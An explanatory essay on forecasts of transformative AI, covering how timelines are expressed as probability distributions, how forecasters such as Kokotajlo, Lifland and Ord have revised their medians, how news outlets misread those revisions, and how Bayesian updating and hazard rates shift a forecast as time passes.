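# Why forecasts of transformative AI are hard to hold steady

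## What a forecast of transformative AI consists of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. An AGI might transform very little for a while if it ran only in one company's data centre and was too expensive to run in many copies. Nobody knows when either will arrive, and well-informed people give dates ranging from next year to the next century.

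*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), traces the concept of transformative AI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 had in mind a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to the review, national policymakers, investors and heads of laboratories who plan research now want to know when it will arrive. Their decisions take a long time to produce results. The same is true of starting a doctorate, a book or a new research field, and such work may well be wasted if it comes to fruition after AI has transformed the world. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord chose his threshold for transformative AI with this in mind, because he wants to know how long present work has to take effect.

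### A timeline is a distribution

A forecast of transformative AI, which people in the field call a timeline, is a probability distribution over the date a stated milestone arrives. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points of probability among the coming years, and may leave some for the far future.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at a small group named the AI Futures Project, has published his distributions in unusual detail. Ord's Forethought essay reports the one that stood in March 2026, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Divided by US presidential terms, it looks like this:

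| Term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | 100% |

Forecasters usually summarize the curve with its mode, median and 80% interval. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date lies outside a range of more than two decades.

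The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. Kokotajlo thought 2028 the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. The mode comes before the median because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the probability rises quickly to its peak and then falls slowly in a long right tail. The table shows this decline, as Kokotajlo's chance of arrival works out at about ten percentage points a year in the current term, nearly nine in the next and about three in the one after.

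The tail exists partly because the inputs to AI progress are projected to grow more slowly over time. In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project pointed out that growth in computing power and the human research workforce slows the further ahead one projects. If the milestone does not come soon, each remaining step takes more calendar time, and the uncertainty spreads over more years. The tail also explains why forecasters usually quote medians and rarely averages. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2050 to 2126 shifts the average date by more than seven years but leaves the median unchanged.

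*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, shows how a forecast's mode, its single most likely year, can be taken for a plain prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the point at which AI systems rapidly improve AI) slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the scenario's date because 2027 was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and the same post suggests reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Many news outlets still reported it as a prediction for 2027. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He thinks "we have no idea, it could be next year or six presidential terms away" summarizes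 Kokotajlo's probability distribution more faithfully than "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance of AI at this level before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The March curve predates these updates but is still useful for its shape.

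### Three forecasts side by side

In the Forethought essay, Ord gives a distribution with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Counted in years from March 2026, his 10%, 50% and 90% points are 3, 12 and 100, while Kokotajlo put his at about 1, 4 and a little over 25. Ord's distribution is roughly Kokotajlo's stretched three or four times. In both, the gap between the median and the 90% point is far longer than the gap between the 10% point and the median. Both men think transformative AI could take several times as long as their median estimate, so their uncertainty is better expressed as a factor than as a fixed number of years either way.

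Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a later median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In 2023 he, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of then-current remote jobs. Ord notes that their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal, despite very different medians.

The three forecasts (Kokotajlo's of March 2026, Ord's, and Erdil's 2045) concern different events. Kokotajlo was predicting when a system with a certain ability would exist. Ord's forecast also requires that ability to have doubled the speed of science and technology, and to be great enough that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, could take over the world. Erdil is predicting when a large part of the economy will be automated. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first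 exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Differences like these probably explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038, though it is hard to say how much.

### Does disagreement oblige anyone to widen?

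Ord's recommendation in the Forethought essay is to hold neither short timelines nor long ones but broad ones. He has two arguments for it.

The simpler argument is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is the forecaster people most associate with early dates, and even his interval covered more than twenty years. The leading estimates that Epoch AI gathered in 2023 all had 80% intervals at least fifty years wide. A layman who copied any of these experts would end up with a broad distribution. The argument's weakness is that experts can change their minds about the width as well as the date. A forecaster who in November 2026 gave 50% to arrival before 2028 had put half of his probability into little more than a year. The other half still falls outside that period, so his forecast is not a point prediction, but the argument is weaker than it was in March.

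The other argument starts from the disagreement among forecasters. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a new country of highly intelligent people would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Erdil says 2045. Both know the field well. Ord argues that a forecaster who holds a narrow range despite such disagreement must think it very unlikely that some of his peers see the matter more clearly than he does, when among real peers that happens half the time.

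The narrow position is demanding. If one forecaster gives 70% to arrival by 2032, a peer gives 20%, and the first considers them equally good guides, he should average the numbers and say 45%. If he trusts himself three times as much as the peer, he should say 57.5%. To stay as high as 68%, he must put 96% of the weight on his own view. That means claiming he is 24 times as likely as the other to be the better guide, which few people could defend about someone they call a peer.

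The argument holds only if the two forecasters are talking about the same event, and often they aren't. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A gap like that between two people is a reason to clarify the question before widening the range. The opinions must also be independent. Lifland and colleagues, the six people who signed the AI Futures Project's November update, worked from a common model and name a single report as their biggest source of evidence, so their agreement counts for much less than six independent opinions would.

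The last condition is harder to judge. A forecaster who has worked through a rival's reasoning and found a definite mistake has less reason to adjust toward the rival's forecast, because he has already used what the rival knew. Specialists who argue with one another every week can fairly say that their stated views already include each other's evidence, and that averaging those views would count it twice. Ord's essay partly answers this by pointing out that the people who disagree come from different fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to assess. A forecaster who feels he has found the mistake should therefore be somewhat suspicious of that feeling.

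Sarma and colleagues claim that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so disagreement does not come only from reading different things. They present this as a finding of their review but do not measure it. An example from the autumn of 2026 partly supports them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic, and the November update concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, read the same report and put the chance of that somewhat under 50%, which is a small difference. Naam disagrees with both much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that the systems manage far shorter tasks in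 real work than the famous charts imply. But he relies on different evidence, so his case is only partly an example of people interpreting the same facts differently.

Ord's argument seems sound for anyone without special knowledge, and it puts a heavy burden of proof on specialists who want an exception. It needs one amendment. A forecaster should give a disagreeing peer's view some weight, but doing so widens the forecaster's range only if it was narrow to begin with. If Kokotajlo and Ord had been forecasting the same event in March and had averaged their curves, the late end of Kokotajlo's range would have moved years later, and the late end of Ord's would have moved earlier.

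### How evidence changes a forecast

Whatever distribution a forecaster starts with, new evidence should change it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability of one hypothesis against that of another. A 25% chance, for instance, is odds of 1 to 3. In this form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

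The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to AGI within five years. An AI system then completes, without help, a software project that would have taken a skilled team a month. She estimates that the chance of seeing this by now was 60% if AGI is less than five years away and 20% if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 3 by this ratio gives 3 to 3, so her forecast rises from 25% to 50%. If she had estimated 60% in both cases, the ratio would have been 1 and her forecast should have stayed at 25%, however much the feat impressed her.

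The same procedure works for a whole timeline, with one hypothesis for each year. The forecaster multiplies each year's probability by the chance of the observation if transformative AI arrived that year, then rescales the results so they add up to 100% again.

The likelihoods come from the forecaster's own expectations, so the same report can surprise one reader and not another. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The result surprised them, and it called for a large update because it would have been much more probable in a faster world. thezvi asked what anyone had expected such a report to contain, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had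 been saying for months about their own pace. A reader who believed the companies would already have made most of that update, and for that reader the report's likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Likelihoods are easier to guess for a striking event than for a quiet period. A forecaster who sees a dramatic new model can at least ask how surprising it is. One who sees little happen for six months has to decide how probable that was if transformative AI is near and how probable if it is far away, and any given date is now six months closer. How far should a forecast move when little happens, and how far do people's forecasts actually move?

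## How published forecasts have moved since 2018

The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) looked for well-known people in AI whose changes of mind about AGI it could plot, and found that most never give a date and the few who do seldom revise it. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland are exceptions. In January 2026 they collected their past median forecasts, with the reasons they could remember, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The table takes its entries from that list and from the project's next two updates. AGI here means the top-expert level of AI used in Kokotajlo's March curve, although some older entries fit that definition only roughly.

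| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
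| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | slightly sooner | slightly sooner |

The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the year and a half by which both men said they had moved.

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, then stayed between 2027 and 2030. Lifland started later and moved more gradually, so their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart in January 2026. The two forecasts did not converge independently. Lifland attributes his move to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo says he moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

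The two oldest entries, 2070 and 2050, are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 2070 is a later guess at the median he would have named. The 2050 entry comes from a similar forecast of 40%. The twenty-year difference between the entries therefore reflects a change of ten percentage points in the chance of parity by 2040. When a forecaster spreads probability thinly over many decades, a small change of opinion moves the median by many years.

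### How newspapers turned two and a half years into seven

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half. Several newspapers made the change look far bigger. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian story, said the date for AI that writes code autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose headline says the end of the world must be postponed, gave much the same account. By October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) had combined the dates into a single claim that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo had by then moved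 his forecast earlier twice.

The 2027 date in these stories was the mode of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the single year he thought most likely. His median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if the forecaster has not changed his mind. In Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, the median is two years later than the mode.

The 2034 date wasn't Kokotajlo's median either. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had released a new computer model of AI progress, and its website by default showed dates calculated from Lifland's estimates. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The site also ran the model with the median value of every input, which does not always produce the median date. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each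 stage is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, and the median for the whole project is eleven years. To find the median date, a modeller has to run the model many times with inputs drawn at random and take the middle result.

Kokotajlo's mode moved from 2027 in April 2025 to 2028 by March 2026, and his median moved from 2028 to December 2030. The AI Futures Project accepts that comparing mode with mode and median with median was tricky, because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Lifland recalls in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were also close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, which made the comparison harder.

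The critic Gary Marcus had drawn a similar conclusion two months before the newspapers did. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this to mean that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That is fair if "probably" can mean odds only slightly better than even. Marcus also declared that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term. Kokotajlo's forecast did not support that claim, since his curve four months later still showed a 28% chance of AGI arriving in that term.

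### Why the medians moved

A published median can change for four reasons. The forecaster may have seen new evidence, reconsidered or remodeled the old evidence, or started forecasting a different event. If the median comes from a group, different people may have answered. Outsiders can learn what AI systems have recently done only from the changes caused by new evidence, and they can identify some of these from the forecasters' notes.

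In July 2022, Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050. He wrote at the time that he had badly underestimated AI progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of competition mathematics and of academic knowledge.

In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. New models had stayed on a fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

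But he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the milestone forward by a little over six months. So roughly a third of the shift came from his changed opinion of what the milestone requires, and most of the rest came from faster measured progress.

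Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has explained why he moved his forecast later and then sooner again. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he moved it later because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible. He moved it sooner in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's own tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. This specific failed prediction gives outsiders an unusually clear record of the evidence behind his move.

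The largest recent move also began with evidence, but much of it is not public. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining on a composite of test scores 1.9 times as fast as before. A Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This roughly matches the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times that greatly surprised Lifland and colleagues, which means one of the two numbers behind their update is openly a guess.

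Anthropic redacted the most important data from a report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that competitors could have used the material to speed up their research. The missing parts include METR's reasons for concluding that growth in computing power cannot explain the acceleration. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

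Lifland nevertheless moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, in a statement that thezvi quotes. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. He and his colleagues applied METR's estimate to their existing model by discarding every simulated future that did not match the estimate. The remaining simulations had a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the recent pace without further acceleration gave the second half of 2027, and an extrapolation based on how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The conclusion therefore does not depend on one model, but most of the methods start from recent progress at Anthropic.

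Some of the evidence had been available earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Other evidence from the same months suggested slower progress. Naam found that from June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. Both findings could be correct, because his data come from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic, and test scores can rise faster than usefulness on messy work.

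Lifland's forecasts have changed more because of new thinking than new evidence. By December 2024 he had moved to 2032, partly because early versions of a model he was helping to build gave earlier dates than he expected. In April 2025 two versions of that model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own forecast was 2030, because the model might be wrong or leave things out, and he put AGI a year later, in 2031. He moved to 2033 in July 2025 after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved again, to 2035, when a replacement model produced its first results. A good part of this four-year shift therefore came from changes to his own modeling, which a newspaper reader could easily have mistaken for a sign of disappointing AI progress.

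It is often hard to tell whether new evidence or further thinking moved a forecast. Kokotajlo credited an argument for his move to 2028 in February 2025, but added that it probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions. In August 2025 he gave a median of about the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, one forecaster described his own timelines. He corrected himself in a second comment, before any new model had come out, mostly because he had thought more carefully. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

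A new model can also leave a forecast almost unchanged. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) supplemented their method based on time horizons with two others, which extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, so the forecasters became more confident and moved their dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo moved his date one further month earlier because events had been moving at about 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had first put that figure at 65% in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

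Other moves have no recorded reason. Lifland's largest recorded change, from 2050 to 2038, came between July 2022 and January 2024, and he says he forgets exactly why. He supposes the reason was faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about an update by Cotra. Without a record of the reasons for a forecast, a forecaster cannot later tell whether it already accounts for a piece of evidence.

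Changes of definition are the easiest to miss, because the chart keeps the same label. Kokotajlo's forecast dropped from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, one of the largest changes in the table. The earlier date was for parity between people and machines, while the later one was for a 50% chance that "the point of no return will happen by 2030", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 that year probably contributed too, but it is impossible to tell from his notes how much of the twenty-year drop came from GPT-3 and how much from the new definition. In November 2023, his forecast of 2027 was for a different event again, the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

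The AI Futures Project changed its definition again in August 2026. Its dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some authors had been assuming there would be none. For those who had allowed for slowdowns, the new condition can only make the date earlier, so the change in definition may account for some of the slight shortening of timelines in August.

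The headline milestone also changed, from an Automated Coder in April to a Superhuman AI Researcher in November. The forecast dates, mid-2028 in April and 2027 in November, are about a year apart. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the more demanding milestone, so the authors' views had moved by more than a year.

### Other forecasters, platforms and surveys

A group's median forecast can move because its membership changes, even if no member changes their mind, so it is useful to follow individuals, as FutureSearch did for 2023 to 2026. It compared people who had made at least two dated forecasts, with some statement of uncertainty, for AI that does most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, almost everyone who changed their forecast moved it later, including Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford,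 and only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

The chart behind this pattern is rough. Its maker applied definitions loosely, and some forecasters changed theirs between forecasts, which could make their views seem to shift when they hadn't. He guessed many of the 80% intervals and rounded the forecast dates to four points in time, so a forecast from August 2025 counts as late 2025. The directions of the shifts are probably more reliable than their sizes. Many of these forecasters also read one another, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt clearly do, so their unanimity in early 2026 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had forecast independently.

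Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions for the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. On this evidence, forecasters who pushed back their AGI dates in 2025 did so shortly before AI progress beat most expectations. That does not show that their dates were wrong, since those dates have yet to arrive.

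Forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone can enter one, seem to have moved later over roughly the first half of 2026, while those of the best-known individuals moved earlier. According to the JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026), the Metaculus median for a general AI system was about 2060 in 2020, 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025, and 2031 in February 2026. The platform's own question list showed October 2032 in late July. The median for an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", was October 2027 in December 2025, according to a list of predictions that jdinkla keeps online, and August 2028 in July 2026. The older figures are second-hand, so a difference of a month or two would mean little, but both medians moved by more than that.

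New members alone could hardly have caused this. About 1,700 people had answered the easier question by December and about 1,800 by July. Even if all hundred newcomers had given very late dates, the midpoint of the ranking would have shifted by only about fifty places. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the result also depends heavily on which existing members updated their forecasts, and we can't tell that from the totals.

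The largest change in a single year appears in the surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Each round uses a new sample, so the change reflects both new opinions and new respondents. Sarma and colleagues also warn that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the whole change in the first median. They trust the direction of the change more, because surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates over about five years.

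The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got a median of 2050 for AGI, far later than any date Kokotajlo or Lifland had given in years. The institute used a demanding definition, which *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes as AI that outdoes a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times what a person would cost. The question also assumed that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. The answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a median without that assumption would be later still. The panel answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

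The investor Nathan Benaich published his *State of AI Report 2026* on 8 October. The last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months was "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions, and Lee reports that he scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but he has set none for AGI.

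## What the passage of time alone does to a forecast

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in mid-2024. AGI could have arrived during those eighteen months but didn't, and for that reason alone the median should have moved later, so the unchanged date doesn't mean that nothing affected the forecast.

To see how far time alone can shift a forecast, imagine a forecaster who publishes a probability distribution for when an AI milestone will arrive, then spends five years on an island without news. When she returns, she learns only that the milestone has not arrived. Real forecasters also see how fast AI has been improving, which can easily outweigh the effect of time, but they can judge that evidence better once they know the effect of time by itself.

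### Deleting the years that have passed

The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date. If the forecaster gives 25% to arrival in the next five years, the survival probability at the end of them is 75%. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next period, given that arrival has not happened yet:

hazard rate = probability of arrival in the period ÷ survival probability at its start

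Suppose a forecaster gave a 6% chance that AGI would arrive in the sixth year after she published, and a 75% chance that it would not arrive in the first five. If AGI has not arrived by the start of the sixth year, that year's hazard rate is 6/75, or 8%. The probability has risen only because the first five years have been ruled out.

Bayes' rule gives the same result, because seeing no AGI after five years was impossible if the true year was one of those five, and certain if it was any later year. The forecaster therefore sets the probability of each elapsed year to zero and divides the probability of every later year by the survival probability. A later year that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. She may not move all the deleted probability to the next few years because AGI is "overdue", or to the distant future because it has "failed to appear".

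If a forecast gave a period probability p and the period passes without transformative AI, the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached a cumulative probability of 50% plus half of p. For example, if a year given 6% passes without it, the median moves to the date by which the original forecast reached 53%. If the original forecast also gave about 6% to each year around its median, the median moves about half a year later.

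The passage of time alone can only move a median date later, or leave it unchanged if the forecast gave no probability to arrival in the elapsed period. The original forecast can still be unbiased, because an arrival during those years would have moved the date sharply earlier. But a forecaster who repeats the same date after a year without transformative AI has, in effect, become more optimistic about the speed of AI. Kokotajlo's decision in 2023 to keep 2027 was a change of view that needed a reason, and the release of GPT-4 that year may have given him a good one.

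### Three curves with the same median

How much later the median date moves depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. The table compares three forecasters who each start with a median ten years away, then see five years pass without transformative AI.

| Shape of the forecast | Chance for the coming year, at the start | The same, after five empty years | New median, in years from the start | Slip |
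| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over 20 years | 5% | 6.7% | 12.5 | 2.5 years |
| Constant hazard | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15 | 5 years |
| Pareto tail | 9.1% | 6.3% | 20 | 10 years |

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within twenty years and spreads her probability evenly over them. The midpoint of her forecast is ten years away. If five years pass without AGI, the midpoint of the remaining fifteen is seven and a half years away, so her expected date has moved back by two and a half years even though her expected wait is shorter. Each year without AGI also raises the probability she gives to the next year, from 5% at the start to 100% if the twentieth year begins without it.

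With a constant hazard, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year does not depend on how long it has already failed to arrive, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying does not depend on its age. A forecaster who assumes this and said "ten years" at the start still says "ten years" now, and will say the same in five years if AGI has not come.

The Pareto forecaster's curve has a much heavier tail. If people have already tried for T years without success, she puts the chance of going another t years without it at T/(T + t), which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. This chance is one half when t = T, so her median remaining wait always equals the wait so far. The table assumes ten years of effort before the start, so after five more years without success, her median remaining wait is fifteen years. Her median date therefore moves two years later for each year that passes without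 success.

After the five years, all three would give nearly the same chance for the coming year, between 6% and 7%, but they would still disagree by a factor of two about how far away the median is. A forecaster's probability for next year is therefore a poor guide to how she will react if the year passes without transformative AI. Knowing whether she expects that probability to rise or fall is more useful.

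A forecaster's hazard, meaning her probability that AGI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't already, can fall even though researchers surely get nearer to AGI over time. This usually happens because she does not know how hard the problem is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AGI is fairly easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. Her probability of AGI in the first year is then 11%. Five years without AGI would be much more surprising if it were easy, so after those years she gives that possibility only 27%. Her probability for the coming year falls to 6.8%, although neither underlying rate has changed.

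Other factors make the hazard rise over time. If AGI needs a certain amount of computing power and companies are buying more every year, they start each year closer to that amount. The AI Futures Project expects that growth to slow eventually, which suggests the hazard will rise for a while and then fall.

Ord's own forecast is broad enough that, while transformative AI doesn't arrive, its median moves later at least as fast as time passes. He gave about a one-in-five chance that it would arrive in the first five years. If it doesn't, his new median is the year by which he originally gave it a 60% chance of arriving. A smooth curve through his published points puts that year at about 2044, roughly six years later than his original median.

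### Kokotajlo's curve, one presidential term at a time

Ord divided Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast by presidential term. In this division the hazard, which is the chance of AGI arriving in a term if it hasn't arrived earlier, rises and then falls. The current term has a 28% chance. If it ends without AGI, 72% of the probability remains, and the chance for the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, or 49%. If that term also ends without AGI, only 37% remains, and the chance for the third term is 13/37, or 35%.

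| | In March 2026 | After one empty term | After two empty terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of arrival in the coming term | 28% | 49% | 35% |
| Chance of arrival by January 2037 | 76% | 67% | 35% |

In January 2029, someone who had kept this curve and learned nothing else should therefore think AGI more likely in the coming term than at any time before. The chance drops four years later because only 13 percentage points of the probability were originally in the third term. Keeping the chance at 49% would have required 18.

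The median also moves. A term without AGI eliminates 28% of the original probability, so the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 64% chance of AGI. That forecast reached 63% by January 2033, so the new median falls a few months later. The median moves from 2030 to 2033, a slip of two or three years in a little under three years. Kokotajlo expected AGI soon and gave a definite most likely year, but his median would still recede nearly as fast as if the hazard were constant.

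A second empty term would move the median to the old 81.5% point, which is around 2040, although the published figures are not enough to determine the exact year. The forecast would by then have moved a decade later solely because AGI had not arrived. Kokotajlo will have plenty of other evidence by 2029, but this calculation covers only the effect of time passing.

### The letter in the desk

In that table, one empty term raises the chance for the coming term and lowers the chance of arrival by 2037. Many people find this combination hard to accept. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied it in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using a problem about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter. The problem is to say how your hope of finding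 the letter changes as you open the drawers one by one and find each empty.

At the start, each of the eight drawers has a 10% chance of holding the letter, and there is a 20% chance that it is elsewhere. This is equivalent to ten equally likely places, two of them outside the desk. After you find i drawers empty, 10 − i places remain. The letter is in the next drawer with probability 1/(10 − i) and somewhere in the desk with probability (8 − i)/(10 − i).

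| Empty drawers so far | Chance for the next drawer | Chance that the letter is in the desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these two numbers short-term and long-term hope. A geneticist told them about a morning when he was waiting for a call from his dean, who had said he might ring between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist doubted that the call would come at all. He had also become more nervous about putting the next bottle of fruit flies to sleep, because a call would interrupt him and the flies would wake up and escape. Both reactions were justified, because the chance that the dean would call at all had fallen while the chance that he would call in the next few minutes had risen.

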